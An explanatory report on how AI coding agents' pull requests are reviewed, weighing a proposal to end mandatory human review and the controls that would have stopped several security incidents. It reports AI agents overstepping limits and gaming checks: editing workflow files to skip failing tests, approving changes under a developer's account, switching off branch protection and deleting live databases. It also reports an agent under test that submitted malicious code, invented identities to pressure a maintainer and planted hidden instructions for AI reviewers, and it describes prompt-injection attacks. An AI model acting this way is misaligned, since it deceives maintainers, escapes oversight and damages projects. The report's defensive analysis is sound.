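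With Claude Code mostly gone, most of the remaining pull requests come from Codex. Across all of AIDev's pull requests, matched or not, 79.3% had no recorded inspection, compared with 49.0% of agents' pull requests in MOSAIC-3M. Codex accounts for 90.2% of AIDev's uninspected merges. The study's totals imply that about 92% of Codex's pull requests went uninspected, against about 35% for the other five agents together. An overall rate for "AI agents" therefore depends heavily on which agents a collection includes.

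### Do maintainers review agents less because they are agents?

Core maintainers often merge their own work without a second opinion, and many of them use agents, which could explain why agents' pull requests get less human review. To rule this out, Soualhi and Suleiman separately analyzed 2,232 pull requests in MOSAIC-3M from outside contributors, meaning accounts with no formal role in the project. Other people reviewed 82.7% of the pull requests by humans and 63.6% of those by agents. After they adjusted for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the project's popularity, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests.

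Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The outside contributors' review rate of 82.7% means odds of 82.7 to 17.3, or about 4.8. Cutting those odds by 63.7% leaves about 1.7, or a review rate of about 63%. The same cut applied to the 72.2% review rate for people's application-only changes in the table above lowers the odds from about 2.6 to 0.94, or a review rate near 49%. This second calculation is only an illustration, because the 72.2% comes from a different subgroup of 79 pull requests. In both calculations the review rate falls by roughly 20 percentage points, a large drop but much smaller than "63.7%" may suggest.

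Soualhi and Suleiman attribute the gap to the agent's identity, but there are other possible explanations. An agent with its own account, such as Devin, may have no formal role in a project even when a maintainer gave it the task, in which case the study would count the maintainer's work as an outsider's. Someone with write access also had to merge each of these pull requests, or set up the automation that did, and may have read the change without commenting.

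Projects that welcome agents may also review everyone's pull requests less. The study adjusted for popularity but did not compare agents and people within the same projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison by using AIDev pull requests from repositories with both agent and human authors. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. This suggests that the choice of projects explains some of the gap, although the paper included pull requests that nobody merged and did not look at outside contributors separately.

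About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who writes one may have read the code closely or may only have noticed a failed check, so a count of human comments can overstate how much people evaluated the code.

Counting only merged pull requests can also exaggerate the gap. If reviewers reject many of the agents' changes, unreviewed changes will make up a larger share of those merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers rejected changes too, in five repositories where nearly all the agents' pull requests came from Devin. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Another account had reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' and 95% of people's. Among pull requests that nobody else had approved, 12% of the agents'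 were merged, compared with 61% of people's, which were usually merged by their own authors.

### When a change alters its own test

Pull requests that change both code and deployment files are especially risky if nobody inspects them, because the workflow file determines which tests run. Suppose an agent changes how an online shop rounds sales tax, and a test fails. The agent has been told to get the build working, so it edits the workflow file in the same pull request to skip that test. The pipeline follows the edited file, the remaining tests pass, and GitHub shows a green tick.

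When an agent's change alters the tests that check it, a tick means only that the code passed the tests the agent left in place. Soualhi and Suleiman call this circular verification. It can also happen by accident, for instance if an agent moves the tests to a new folder and the pipeline no longer finds them all. Once someone merges the change, the weaker pipeline is also used to test everyone else's later work.

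Nobody has measured how often agents weaken their own tests in this way. Soualhi and Suleiman recorded which files changed but not what the edits did. More than 70% of the agents' changes that touched both code and deployment files involved the pipeline. These pipeline changes made up a little over 3% of all agents' merged pull requests. Many were probably harmless, such as adding a step to build a new component. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects require a person other than the author to approve any change to pipeline or server files, and turn off automatic merging for such changes. Projects could also run the old version of the pipeline on the new code, so that a pull request can't change how it is tested.

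### Security-related changes

Maintainers appear to take more care over agents' security work. For *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (January 2026), Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues searched 33,596 pull requests from AIDev for security terms, then checked the matches by hand. They confirmed 1,293 that were meant to fix a vulnerability or otherwise reduce a security risk. Maintainers had merged 61.5% of those that had been closed, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. The median time from opening to closing was 3.9 hours for security changes and under seven minutes for the rest. Security changes also received more than twice as many comments.

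Much of the difference in merge rates comes from size. Siddiq and colleagues sorted the pull requests into three groups by description length. Maintainers merged security changes slightly more often than other changes in the short and medium groups, but less often in the longest group (53.4% against 60.2%), which contained three-quarters of the closed security changes. Large security changes also took a median of 16.5 hours to close, compared with 5.7 hours for other large changes, which may reflect some extra caution.

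Part of the overall gap of 15.8 points also comes from the mix of agents. The overall gap is wider than that of any single agent, which ranges from 15.0 points for Claude Code to slightly below zero for Codex and Cursor. Codex produced most of the pull requests but few of the security-related ones, and maintainers merged about 86% of each kind. Its many quick merges therefore raise the merge rate for non-security changes and shorten their median time to close. One repository supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 pull requests.

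In the same repositories, 79.2% of people's security changes were merged, only 4.3 points below the rate for their other work. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially wary of security changes from agents. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't correct agents' 15.8-point gap for size or for the mix of agents, so it probably exaggerates the effect.

These results are compatible with Soualhi and Suleiman's, because Siddiq and colleagues measured how often maintainers accepted a change and how long they took, not how many changes they merged without comment. One of their categories resembles the split between quick, silent merges and slow, reviewed ones. Security changes to configuration or compliance rules had the shortest median time to close of any category, at 52 minutes, but the longest mean, at more than five days. Maintainers dealt with many of these changes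 almost at once and left others open for weeks.

### More review since 2025, but perhaps less careful review

Soualhi and Suleiman's data come from a period when maintainers reviewed an unusually small share of agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the pull request histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, the unreviewed share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for people's pull requests. Agents' median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

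Agarwal and colleagues count a comment by the pull request's own author as human review, and the improvement looks smaller under a stricter definition. In the average project, over the whole study period, 34.5% of agents' merged pull requests had no human review and another 40.1% had comments only from the author. This means nobody else took part in about 75% of agents' merged pull requests, compared with 52% of people's.

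The share of agents' pull requests merged without human review depends on whether the agent or the developer who ran it counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer's review counts, and only 34.5% went unreviewed. If the agent is a tool, the developer was reviewing their own work, and the figure is about 75%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both views defensible. The developer's review is a partial safeguard, since they can catch the agent's slips but are less likely than a colleague to notice that the request itself was a mistake.

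The studies' results vary so much largely because they count different things:

| Study | What it counts | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soualhi and Suleiman, MOSAIC-3M, code and deployment files | Merged with no review or comment from another person | 56.2% | 19.0% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026 | Merged with no human comment or review, even from the author | About 12% | About 14% |
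| Agarwal and colleagues, average project, whole period | Merged with nobody but the author taking part | About 75% | 52% |
| Duma and colleagues, shared repositories | No visible human reviewer, merged or not | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| *Merged, Not Measured*, five repositories | No review or comment from another account, merged or not | 11% | 5% |

More frequent review is not necessarily more careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they put 22% less effort into comments on particular lines of code. Their approval of people's pull requests did not rise over the same months. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), adjusted for the date and the size of the change and still found that approval rose with experience, for 65% of the reviewers.

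Both papers treat this as possible habituation, in which reviewers get used to approving agents' work and stop looking closely. But the reviewers may instead have learned which tasks an agent does well and assigned it more of those, so that more of its code deserved approval. The approval rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing how many flaws the same reviewers missed early on and later would help.

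Even when a person comments, the code often stays as the agent wrote it. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged pull requests by agents, all with human comments. In 79.1% of them, the agent had made no visible revisions in response to feedback and no reviewer had added changes. Reviewers had clearly shaped the result in 15.4%, and 5.5% were unclear. Reviewers had shaped 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests, but only one of Codex's 167. Some of the unrevised pull requests may have needed no correction.

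### Approvals that an agent submits

All of these studies could miss a person who inspected the code without leaving a record. They could also mistake an agent's approval for a person's. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes such approvals at Manji's own company, Bashi AI, a London startup that analyses loans. The company was preparing for a security audit and required every change to its main branch to have an approval from an account other than that of the change's author. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into that branch, excluding those by update bots, met the rule. In 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's GitHub account.

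Manji had set the agents up to submit approvals under his name. He made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which. GitHub shows them all as ordinary approvals by Manji, so a researcher counting reviews would class every one as human. Manji also notes that approvals from GitHub's own Copilot reviewer can now count towards the number a project requires, though these appear under Copilot's name.

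Before 3 October, the company's agents had also switched off branch protection for individual merges. A merge script had recorded failed tests as passed. This account comes from the person who ran the agents and covers only one small company, so it doesn't show how common the practice is elsewhere. Manji could trace the approvals only because he had saved the agents' session transcripts, which Claude Code deletes after about 30 days.

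## The proposal to end mandatory human code review

Many maintainers already merge agents' pull requests with no recorded human inspection. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) proposes making this normal practice for most changes. Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that agents can now review code, and that requiring a person to approve every change has more drawbacks than benefits.

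Researchers usually give code review four purposes: finding defects, enforcing a common style, spreading knowledge within the team and keeping colleagues aware of how the code is changing. Monperrus argues that agents can serve all four more cheaply. A person typically reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also examine the whole file, its history and every test. The agent can repair a defect and rerun the tests without waiting for a colleague, and it can explain each change to the team more fully than a busy reviewer would.

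He adds that human review is less effective than its reputation suggests. He cites a 2015 paper on Microsoft, which concluded that reviews there did not find deep errors of logic, and other research in which reviewers' comments were mostly about questions, style and small improvements. Yet developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for a useful response.

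Most companies that adopt coding agents have a person approve the code the agent writes. Monperrus calls this a dead end. AI-written code tends to look right, and often passes its tests, even when it contains subtle errors. Checking it properly takes so much effort that people approve it without real scrutiny. Agents also produce code faster without giving reviewers more time to read it, so the queue grows and reviewers come under more pressure to approve. He proposes having a second, independent agent review the code instead.

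The proposal is narrower than the paper's title. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible. A person would also step in when the reviewing agent reports that it is unsure. Agents alone would approve ordinary features, bug fixes, dependency updates and reorganisations of existing code.

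The paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence it relies on is uneven. Monperrus emphasises SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, on which the best systems went from solving under 2% of the tasks to more than 70% in about two years. But SWE-bench gives the agent a description of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to notice flaws that nobody has reported. The two studies he cites on the quality of AI reviews date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's agents, which may be much better. For the claim that people approve agents' code with little scrutiny, he cites the 2015 Microsoft paper, which predates coding agents. Newer studies provide better evidence for that claim.

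### Teams that say they work this way

StrongDM, which makes security software, has gone further than Monperrus recommends. In February 2026, its chief technology officer published a set of rules that includes "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Another rule forbids people to write code. People instead describe what the software should do and the situations it has to handle, and agents write and test the code until it behaves as described. StrongDM runs these tests against simulated copies of outside services such as Slack.

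Willison (2026) saw a demonstration of the team's work before the company described it publicly. This is some independent confirmation that the method exists, but it doesn't show how often the software fails. The tests' reliability also depends on how accurate the simulated services are. In GitInject, even the best simulator missed most of the attacks that worked on real build machines.

Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an internal OpenAI product for which the Codex agent wrote every line over five months, including the tests and the build pipeline's configuration. People can still review agent-written code, so this doesn't by itself put the team in the same category as StrongDM. A commentary on the post, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues that a good setup for agents should direct human attention where it matters most, which is close to Monperrus's position.

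### Reading half a million lines

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how agents can produce far more code than people can read. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes, so in May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate the whole program. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and that the work took 11 days. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased Anthropic model, so his account also promotes the company's product.

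If a careful reviewer reads 200 to 400 lines an hour, reading 535,496 lines once would take about 1,340 to 2,680 hours, or 33 to 67 forty-hour weeks. Finishing within the 11 days would take 15 to 30 people reading eight hours every day. The reading speed is an assumption, and a literal translation may be faster to read than new code. But the pull request added more than a million lines, about twice the number used in this estimate.

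Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million individual checks, is written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could check the Rust version in the same way as the old one. Sumner merged the port only after the whole suite had passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were running. That guarded against an agent passing by weakening its own tests.

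Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. Another instance then made the corrections. Sumner watched this process for most of the 11 days and read "a lot of the code" alongside the original, though he doesn't say how much.

By July, the Bun team had found and fixed 19 regressions, or things that worked before the port but not after it. The new version also fixed 128 older bugs. Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since 17 June, and Willison supported that claim by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code.

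This is a good result for a change that nobody could have read in full, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The old program defined the correct behaviour in almost every case, and thousands of tests already checked it, whereas a new feature has neither. The person who knew the code best also supervised the port closely, so the result is better evidence for replacing line-by-line reading than for removing people from the process.

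### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a more ordinary case, a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

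The monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of that increase. The researchers compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI tools, adjusted for changes that affected everyone, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times.

Review did not keep up:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
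| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. That fits Monperrus's prediction well, because people became able to approve more code but not to discuss more of it.

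The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been catching many serious errors, one might expect more reverts with less review, so the revert rate supports Monperrus too.

The support is limited, however, because people revert only the flaws they notice. Snowflake's vulnerable workflow stayed in place until Wiz reported it, and a less visible flaw could last for years. He and colleagues point out that their measures don't capture security incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain, and they don't rule out a decline in quality. The number of reverts per developer also rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level, which the rate doesn't show. People still reviewed two-thirds of the pull requests, so the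 company never tried the arrangement Monperrus proposes.

### Do people still read the code?

Reviewers may read code carefully and approve it without comment, so this company's figures can't prove that its reviewers stopped paying attention. A wider study of merged pull requests, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), found that people were writing fewer comments per thousand lines, which also suggests that they were reading less closely. Comment rates fell for code written without AI too, and converged with those for AI-written code, so reviewers may simply be overloaded, whoever wrote the code.

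Other evidence counts against the idea that people approve agents' work with little scrutiny. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than pull requests from people. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. Some of these comments may be commands to an AI tool, which Duma and colleagues found were common on agents' pull requests.

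Monperrus is probably right that a rule requiring approval doesn't guarantee scrutiny, but reviewers don't approve everything blindly. If the main problem is overload, a team could let agents approve routine changes or limit how much its agents submit. Monperrus gives little attention to limiting submissions because he sees the rise in output as a benefit to preserve.

### Can several AI reviewers replace a person?

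Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer can miss a defect and approve the change without any sign of doubt. His main answer is to use several independent agents, perhaps built on different models, and to merge only if all of them approve.

How much this helps depends on whether the agents miss the same flaws. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of flaws. If their errors are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the pair still misses 10%. Between these extremes, the pair misses a share equal to p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%.

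More reviewers cannot make up for a blind spot that all of them share. The middle column below assumes that 5% of flaws are invisible to every reviewer, and that each one misses enough of the others, independently, to bring its own total to 10%:

| Number of reviewers | Flaws missed if errors are independent | Flaws missed if 5% are invisible to all | Flaws missed if errors are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
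| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

Nobody knows which column real AI reviewers resemble. Monperrus concedes that a model may fail to notice the kind of security flaw it tends to write, but cites no measurement of how often two AI reviewers miss the same flaw. Researchers could measure this by planting known flaws in real code and counting how many each reviewer missed and how many they all missed.

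Bun's port offers some indirect evidence. Early on, Claude replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner then added a rule telling the Claude instances that reviewed the code to reject such comments. He probably would not have needed the rule if the reviewers had already been doing this reliably, so the writer and the reviewers may have shared a weakness. Telling the reviewers what to look for apparently fixed the problem.

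The 19 regressions also reached the merged code despite two reviewers. In one, the port had reduced a storage block from 2,048 to 64, and a comment in the code described the smaller number as a temporary stand-in. Large projects later hit the limit. Either both reviewers missed the problem or nobody acted on their objection. A person might have questioned the comment, though perhaps not after reading several hundred thousand other lines. Sumner doesn't say how many flaws the reviewers caught in total, so the rate at which they missed flaws is unknown.

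The evidence of shared failures is stronger when someone is trying to deceive the AI reviewers. In GitInject, most of the models from each of the three companies obeyed hostile instruction files, so choosing reviewers from different companies would have helped only if the team had picked one of the two models that resisted. An attacker can also test and revise a malicious change on the same models until they all approve it, as with packages written to lure agents. Monperrus acknowledges that prompt injection has no complete defence and that human reviewers are not exposed to it.

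Requiring every reviewer to approve also blocks more sound changes. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of them, independently of the others, five reviewers will block about 23%. OpenAI, where an AI reviewer examines every internal pull request, instead accepted somewhat more missed flaws in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many. That trade-off is sensible for a tool that assists people, but less suitable if nobody else checks the code.

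AI reviewers do not seem to favour code written by other programs. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that bots' pull requests were less likely to be merged after a review by GitHub's Copilot, while people's were slightly more likely. The study counts merges, so it doesn't show whether Copilot found the flaws that mattered.

People's errors are not independent either, since a second approver may rely on the first or on the same green tick. But a person and a model probably share fewer weaknesses than two copies of one model do. If so, replacing one of three AI reviewers with a person could catch more flaws than adding a fourth AI, though no one in this debate has tested that.

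### The Mythos 5 pull request

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an agent under test submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent, which ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, invented several identities to press the human maintainer to accept the change. One of these identities claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI had been measuring how well agents could break into a simulated network, and this agent went outside the exercise. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the conditions differed from those of public use.

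AISI credits the maintainer with catching the code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that an outsider had publicly warned that the code was malicious before the maintainer closed the pull request. Most reviewers don't get that kind of help. AISI warns that several cases were close calls that depended on people being alert.

The incident is good evidence that human judgement can stop a determined agent, but it doesn't show that an AI reviewer would have failed. AI reviewers have recognised malicious pull requests elsewhere, as Claude did at ambient-code. Monperrus could also reply that code from a stranger is high-risk and would still go to a person under his proposal. But an AI reviewer would have faced an extra danger, because the agent had planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools.

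The false account exploited a weakness that a panel of similar reviewers also has. The maintainer seemed to have a second opinion, but it came from the agent that had written the code. Maintainers who count approvals have to know that they come from separate reviewers, whether people or programs.

Later tests suggest that the likelihood of an attack depends heavily on the model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point in its record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. This supports Monperrus's suggestion of using different models to write and review code. But AISI noted that other models had also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests, so a different model isn't necessarily safe.

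### Who decides that a change is routine?

Monperrus's proposal depends on correctly identifying which changes agents can approve alone. He includes dependency updates, but the attacks through Dependabot and the PromptMink packages both looked like ordinary dependency changes. The change that introduced Snowflake's flaw also looked like routine maintenance.

If an agent decides which changes are risky, an attacker can try to deceive it at that step instead of during the review. A fixed rule is harder to manipulate. It could require a person to review every change to a workflow file, every new package and every outside contribution, regardless of how the change is described. The person might still miss the flaw, but an attacker could not avoid the check by making the change look routine.

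People also take responsibility for code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's rules disrupt the usual way of assigning that responsibility, and that existing regulation is not ready for the change. Monperrus would require a named person only for regulated code. That may satisfy the law, but customers can suffer just as much when unregulated software fails, and somebody has to understand the code well enough to repair it. He admits that teams may lose some shared understanding and suggests replacing it through pair programming and mentoring, though both would take up some of the time saved by ending review.

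Each exception reduces the saving further. Monperrus expects that agents could approve the "vast majority" of changes alone, but gives no measurement of how many would qualify.

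## What the cases have in common, and which controls would have helped

Most of these cases involved a credential, name or file that carried more power than anyone had checked:

| Case | Trusted item | Access it carried | Attacker? | Missing check | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megalodon and the worms that committed as "claude" | Stolen tokens and keys | Repositories the owners could write to | Yes | Required review before changes reach a branch | Not known |
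| Manifold's test of a Claude reviewer | Name in the author field | An approval that led to a merge | Researchers | The authenticated account | It was a test |
| Claude Code Action | Any account ending in "[bot]" | A route to write access | Researcher | The app's permissions | RyotaK reported it privately |
| Cline | A public issue title, then a stored npm token | Publishing to Cline's users | Yes | Separation of issue sorting from releases; a test of the old token | The attacker added only an unwanted program |
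| GitInject | Instruction file in an unmerged pull request | The reviewer's credentials and verdict | Researchers | Whether anyone had merged the file | Test repositories |
| Amazon Q | A build's access token, then the official extension | Source code, then users' files and cloud accounts | Yes | Read-only token; approval before release | A syntax error, according to Amazon |
| False Claude Code extension | The extension's ID in Cursor's marketplace | Users' machines | Yes | A signature check by the editor | Remote login was off on most machines |
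| Snowflake | An issue title inserted into a script | A token that could read internal projects | Researchers' AI agent | Safe handling of the title | Snowflake repaired it on the day of the break-in |
| Replit | An agent told to freeze the code | The live database | No | Separate development and production databases | Rollback |
| Kiro | An engineer's role | A production environment | No | A second person's approval | One service in one region, according to Amazon |
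| PocketOS | A token in an unrelated file | Everything in the Railway account | No | Confirmation or delay before deletion | Railway could still recover the data |

The most common weakness was access beyond what the task required. This was true in the Cline, Amazon Q, Replit and PocketOS cases and, by Amazon's account, in the Kiro case.

The owners' safeguards were rarely what limited the damage. Replit's rollback was deliberate, but Amazon Q's users were protected because the attacker made a mistake, and Cline's because the attacker held back. The same access could have done far more harm, so the outcomes understate the danger.

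A model that resisted every prompt injection would have stopped the attack on Cline and those in GitInject, but it would not have helped with Megalodon, Snowflake's script or the false extension, because none of them depended on fooling a model. This matters because most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement, according to Jha and colleagues' survey of 142 studies.

The cases also differ in how much of the damage the owners could undo. An owner can restore a deleted database from a backup, but once a thief has read a password, the owner can only replace it and has to find every place that still accepts the old one.

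These cases show where a particular control would have interrupted the events. They don't show how often each weakness causes harm, because they include only incidents that someone noticed and publicised.

### Checking the account instead of the name

sisaku-security's *Bot Conditions Rule*, documentation for a program that checks workflow files, recommends comparing the account that opened the pull request, which doesn't change afterwards, with the bot the project expects. Checking the "actor" is unsafe, as Vincent showed, even by numeric ID instead of name. In his attack the actor really was Dependabot, so the ID would have matched too.

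This check would have stopped Vincent's attack and exposed the forged author in Manifold's test. Claude Code Action also needed to look up whether the app had any permissions in the project. The change takes a few lines in a workflow file and slows nobody down.

This control would have made no difference to Megalodon or the worms, where attackers used valid credentials. Someone with write access can push to a bot's branch after the bot opens the pull request, so a workflow that merges automatically has to check who made the latest push as well as who opened the pull request. sisaku-security warns that an attacker could rename an account to "dependabot[bot]", but this seems doubtful because GitHub restricts such names, according to the same page.

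### A separate, narrow identity for each agent

A team can give each agent its own account and keys, with only the permissions its task needs, instead of letting it use a developer's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, recommends this, along with keeping a register of approved agents and using credentials that expire when the job ends.

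Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its role had lacked permission to do so. With separate accounts for agents, GitHub would also have shown which approvals at Manji's company came from an agent. At PocketOS, a staging-only account would have been enough only if the agent had also been unable to read the file containing the more powerful token. An agent with a narrow identity also has to run on a machine, or in an isolated part of one, that holds no other credentials.

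GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* describes composite identity, a version of this that the company sells. It limits an agent to what both the agent and the person who started it are allowed to do. If the agent can write to two repositories and the person to only one of them, the agent can write only to that one. A stranger who triggers the agent therefore gains no extra permissions. But if a maintainer asks the agent to read a stranger's issue, a prompt injection in the issue can still misuse the permissions the agent shares with the maintainer.

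Expiry helps most when an attacker waits before using a stolen credential. The attacker who published the altered version of Cline used a token that had been exposed for at least a week, and a token that lasted an hour would have expired by then. Other attackers act much faster. Elastic, a security software company, found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

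Most of the work in limiting an agent's permissions is deciding what each task requires. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent fails halfway through and someone is tempted to widen them. Some tasks also need dangerous permissions, as Grigorev's did when his agent had to delete duplicate systems. The Australian Signals Directorate also points out that an intruder who takes over an agent's account leaves records that look like the agent's normal work.

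### Keeping secrets away from agents that read public text

A project can split the work into two jobs. In the first, an agent reads an issue or pull request and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as one label from a list. This job has no secrets except the key for the agent's model, cannot change the repository and shares no cache with other jobs. The second job has permission to apply the label, and runs an ordinary script that rejects any answer not on the list. A hostile issue can then cause a wrong label, which a maintainer can correct.

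This arrangement would have protected Cline's publishing credentials even if the agent had followed every instruction in the issue title. It would also have prevented the credential thefts in Comment and Control. The same principle applies to Snowflake's workflow, which contained no agent. A Jira token that could only create tickets would not have given Wiz's agent access to the company's internal projects.

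This separation makes the agent less useful, because it can't run the code to reproduce a bug and can't push a fix. The agent's model key is still exposed, so the owner should limit how much anyone can spend with it. The separation also can't prevent a misleading review like the one in GitInject, which required no secrets or write access.

### Human approval for changes to workflow files

A project can apply GitHub's rule for code owners to the folder of workflow files. An agent can then change the shop's tax calculation under the normal rules, but a person has to approve any change to how the pipeline tests or deploys code. This adds little review work, since few of the merged agent pull requests that Soualhi and Suleiman studied changed the pipeline.

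Megalodon's commits went straight to default branches, so a rule requiring a pull request would have blocked many of them. The rule has to cover administrators too, since some of the stolen keys may have had administrator rights. A rule that covers only the main branch would not have stopped Mini Shai-Hulud, which put its workflow on a new branch, where it ran at once. Projects can guard against this by storing their secrets so that only jobs on protected branches can use them.

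For Snowflake, the rule would have guaranteed that a particular person approved the new workflow, but that person could still have missed the flaw. Running a checker such as zizmor first and showing the approver its warnings would probably have worked better than either measure alone.

### Binding an approval to everything that will run

A person who approves a deployment usually sees one file or command, but the run may read many other files that can determine what it does. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives the example of a workflow file that starts Terraform, a program that creates cloud resources from descriptions in other files. The approval system stores a digest of the workflow file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. After the approval, someone edits a Terraform file so that the deployed software can write to a storage area it could previously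 only read. The workflow file's digest still matches, so the run goes ahead with a permission that nobody approved.

Hossen uses the term "authority set" for the repository files that a run is set up to read. An approval is sound if it records the content of every file in that set, so that a change to any of them cancels the approval. It is exact if it also records nothing else, so that an unrelated edit, such as a correction to the documentation, leaves the approval in force.

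To find out how often the problem could arise, Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. At least one file in the authority set changed in 542 commits, and 296 of those (54.6%) did not change the approved file. All were ordinary development work. Hossen had chosen repositories in which the approved file relied on others. One repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. These figures don't measure how often attackers exploit the gap, and none of the attacks in the table depended on it. The attack RyotaK described, in which someone edits an issue after a permission check, works in a similar way.

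The same problem weakens rules about workflow files. A rule that covered only the approved file would have alerted a person to 246 of the 542 commits. Hossen demonstrated on a copy of a public repository that changing a 1 to a 0 in a settings file removed the human approval required for high-risk changes. The policy program that read the setting was still the version the reviewer had approved.

The simplest remedy for a single run is to approve one commit and run exactly that commit, which fixes the content of every file in the repository. This doesn't suit a standing approval, such as permission for an agent to run a deployment command whenever it needs to, because any new commit would end the approval. Hossen reports that Claude Code and Codex match standing approvals against the text of the command and record no file content. An approval tied to the authority set would have needed renewal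 on about one commit in ten. The rate ranged from 2% for policy files to 47% for workflow steps that a repository defined for its own use.

Somebody also has to list the files. When Hossen gave Codex and Claude Code this task, their records covered every necessary file available to them in 59 of 62 runs. But two of Claude Code's eight records for one deployment omitted all 42 Terraform files and looked as valid as the rest. The task was also hard to do by hand. Of the 30 draft lists Hossen checked manually, 12 needed changes and another seven could not be completed. Hossen recommends taking the list from something the approval system can verify, such as Terraform's record of the files it used, and treating the agent's list only as a suggestion.

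Even a complete list covers only the repository. Cline's nightly job loaded packages from a cache, so the attacker's code could have run even if every file in an approved commit matched. The job must either check packages, outside components and cached files separately or run without them.

### Gradual release with automatic rollback

In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its customers and watches for errors before sending it to everyone else. If errors pass a set limit, software automatically restores the old version. If a faulty release reaches 1% of customers and the system withdraws it after ten minutes, the average disruption across all customers is six seconds, compared with six hours if the fault affects everyone for that long.

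This could have reduced the effect of a faulty deployment like the one Amazon blamed for its March 2026 shopping outage. It would not have helped PocketOS or Replit, where the agents acted directly on live data. Restoring old code also doesn't repair records that the new code changed. Malware that copies passwords may cause no errors, and withdrawing it doesn't recover the passwords it has already sent.

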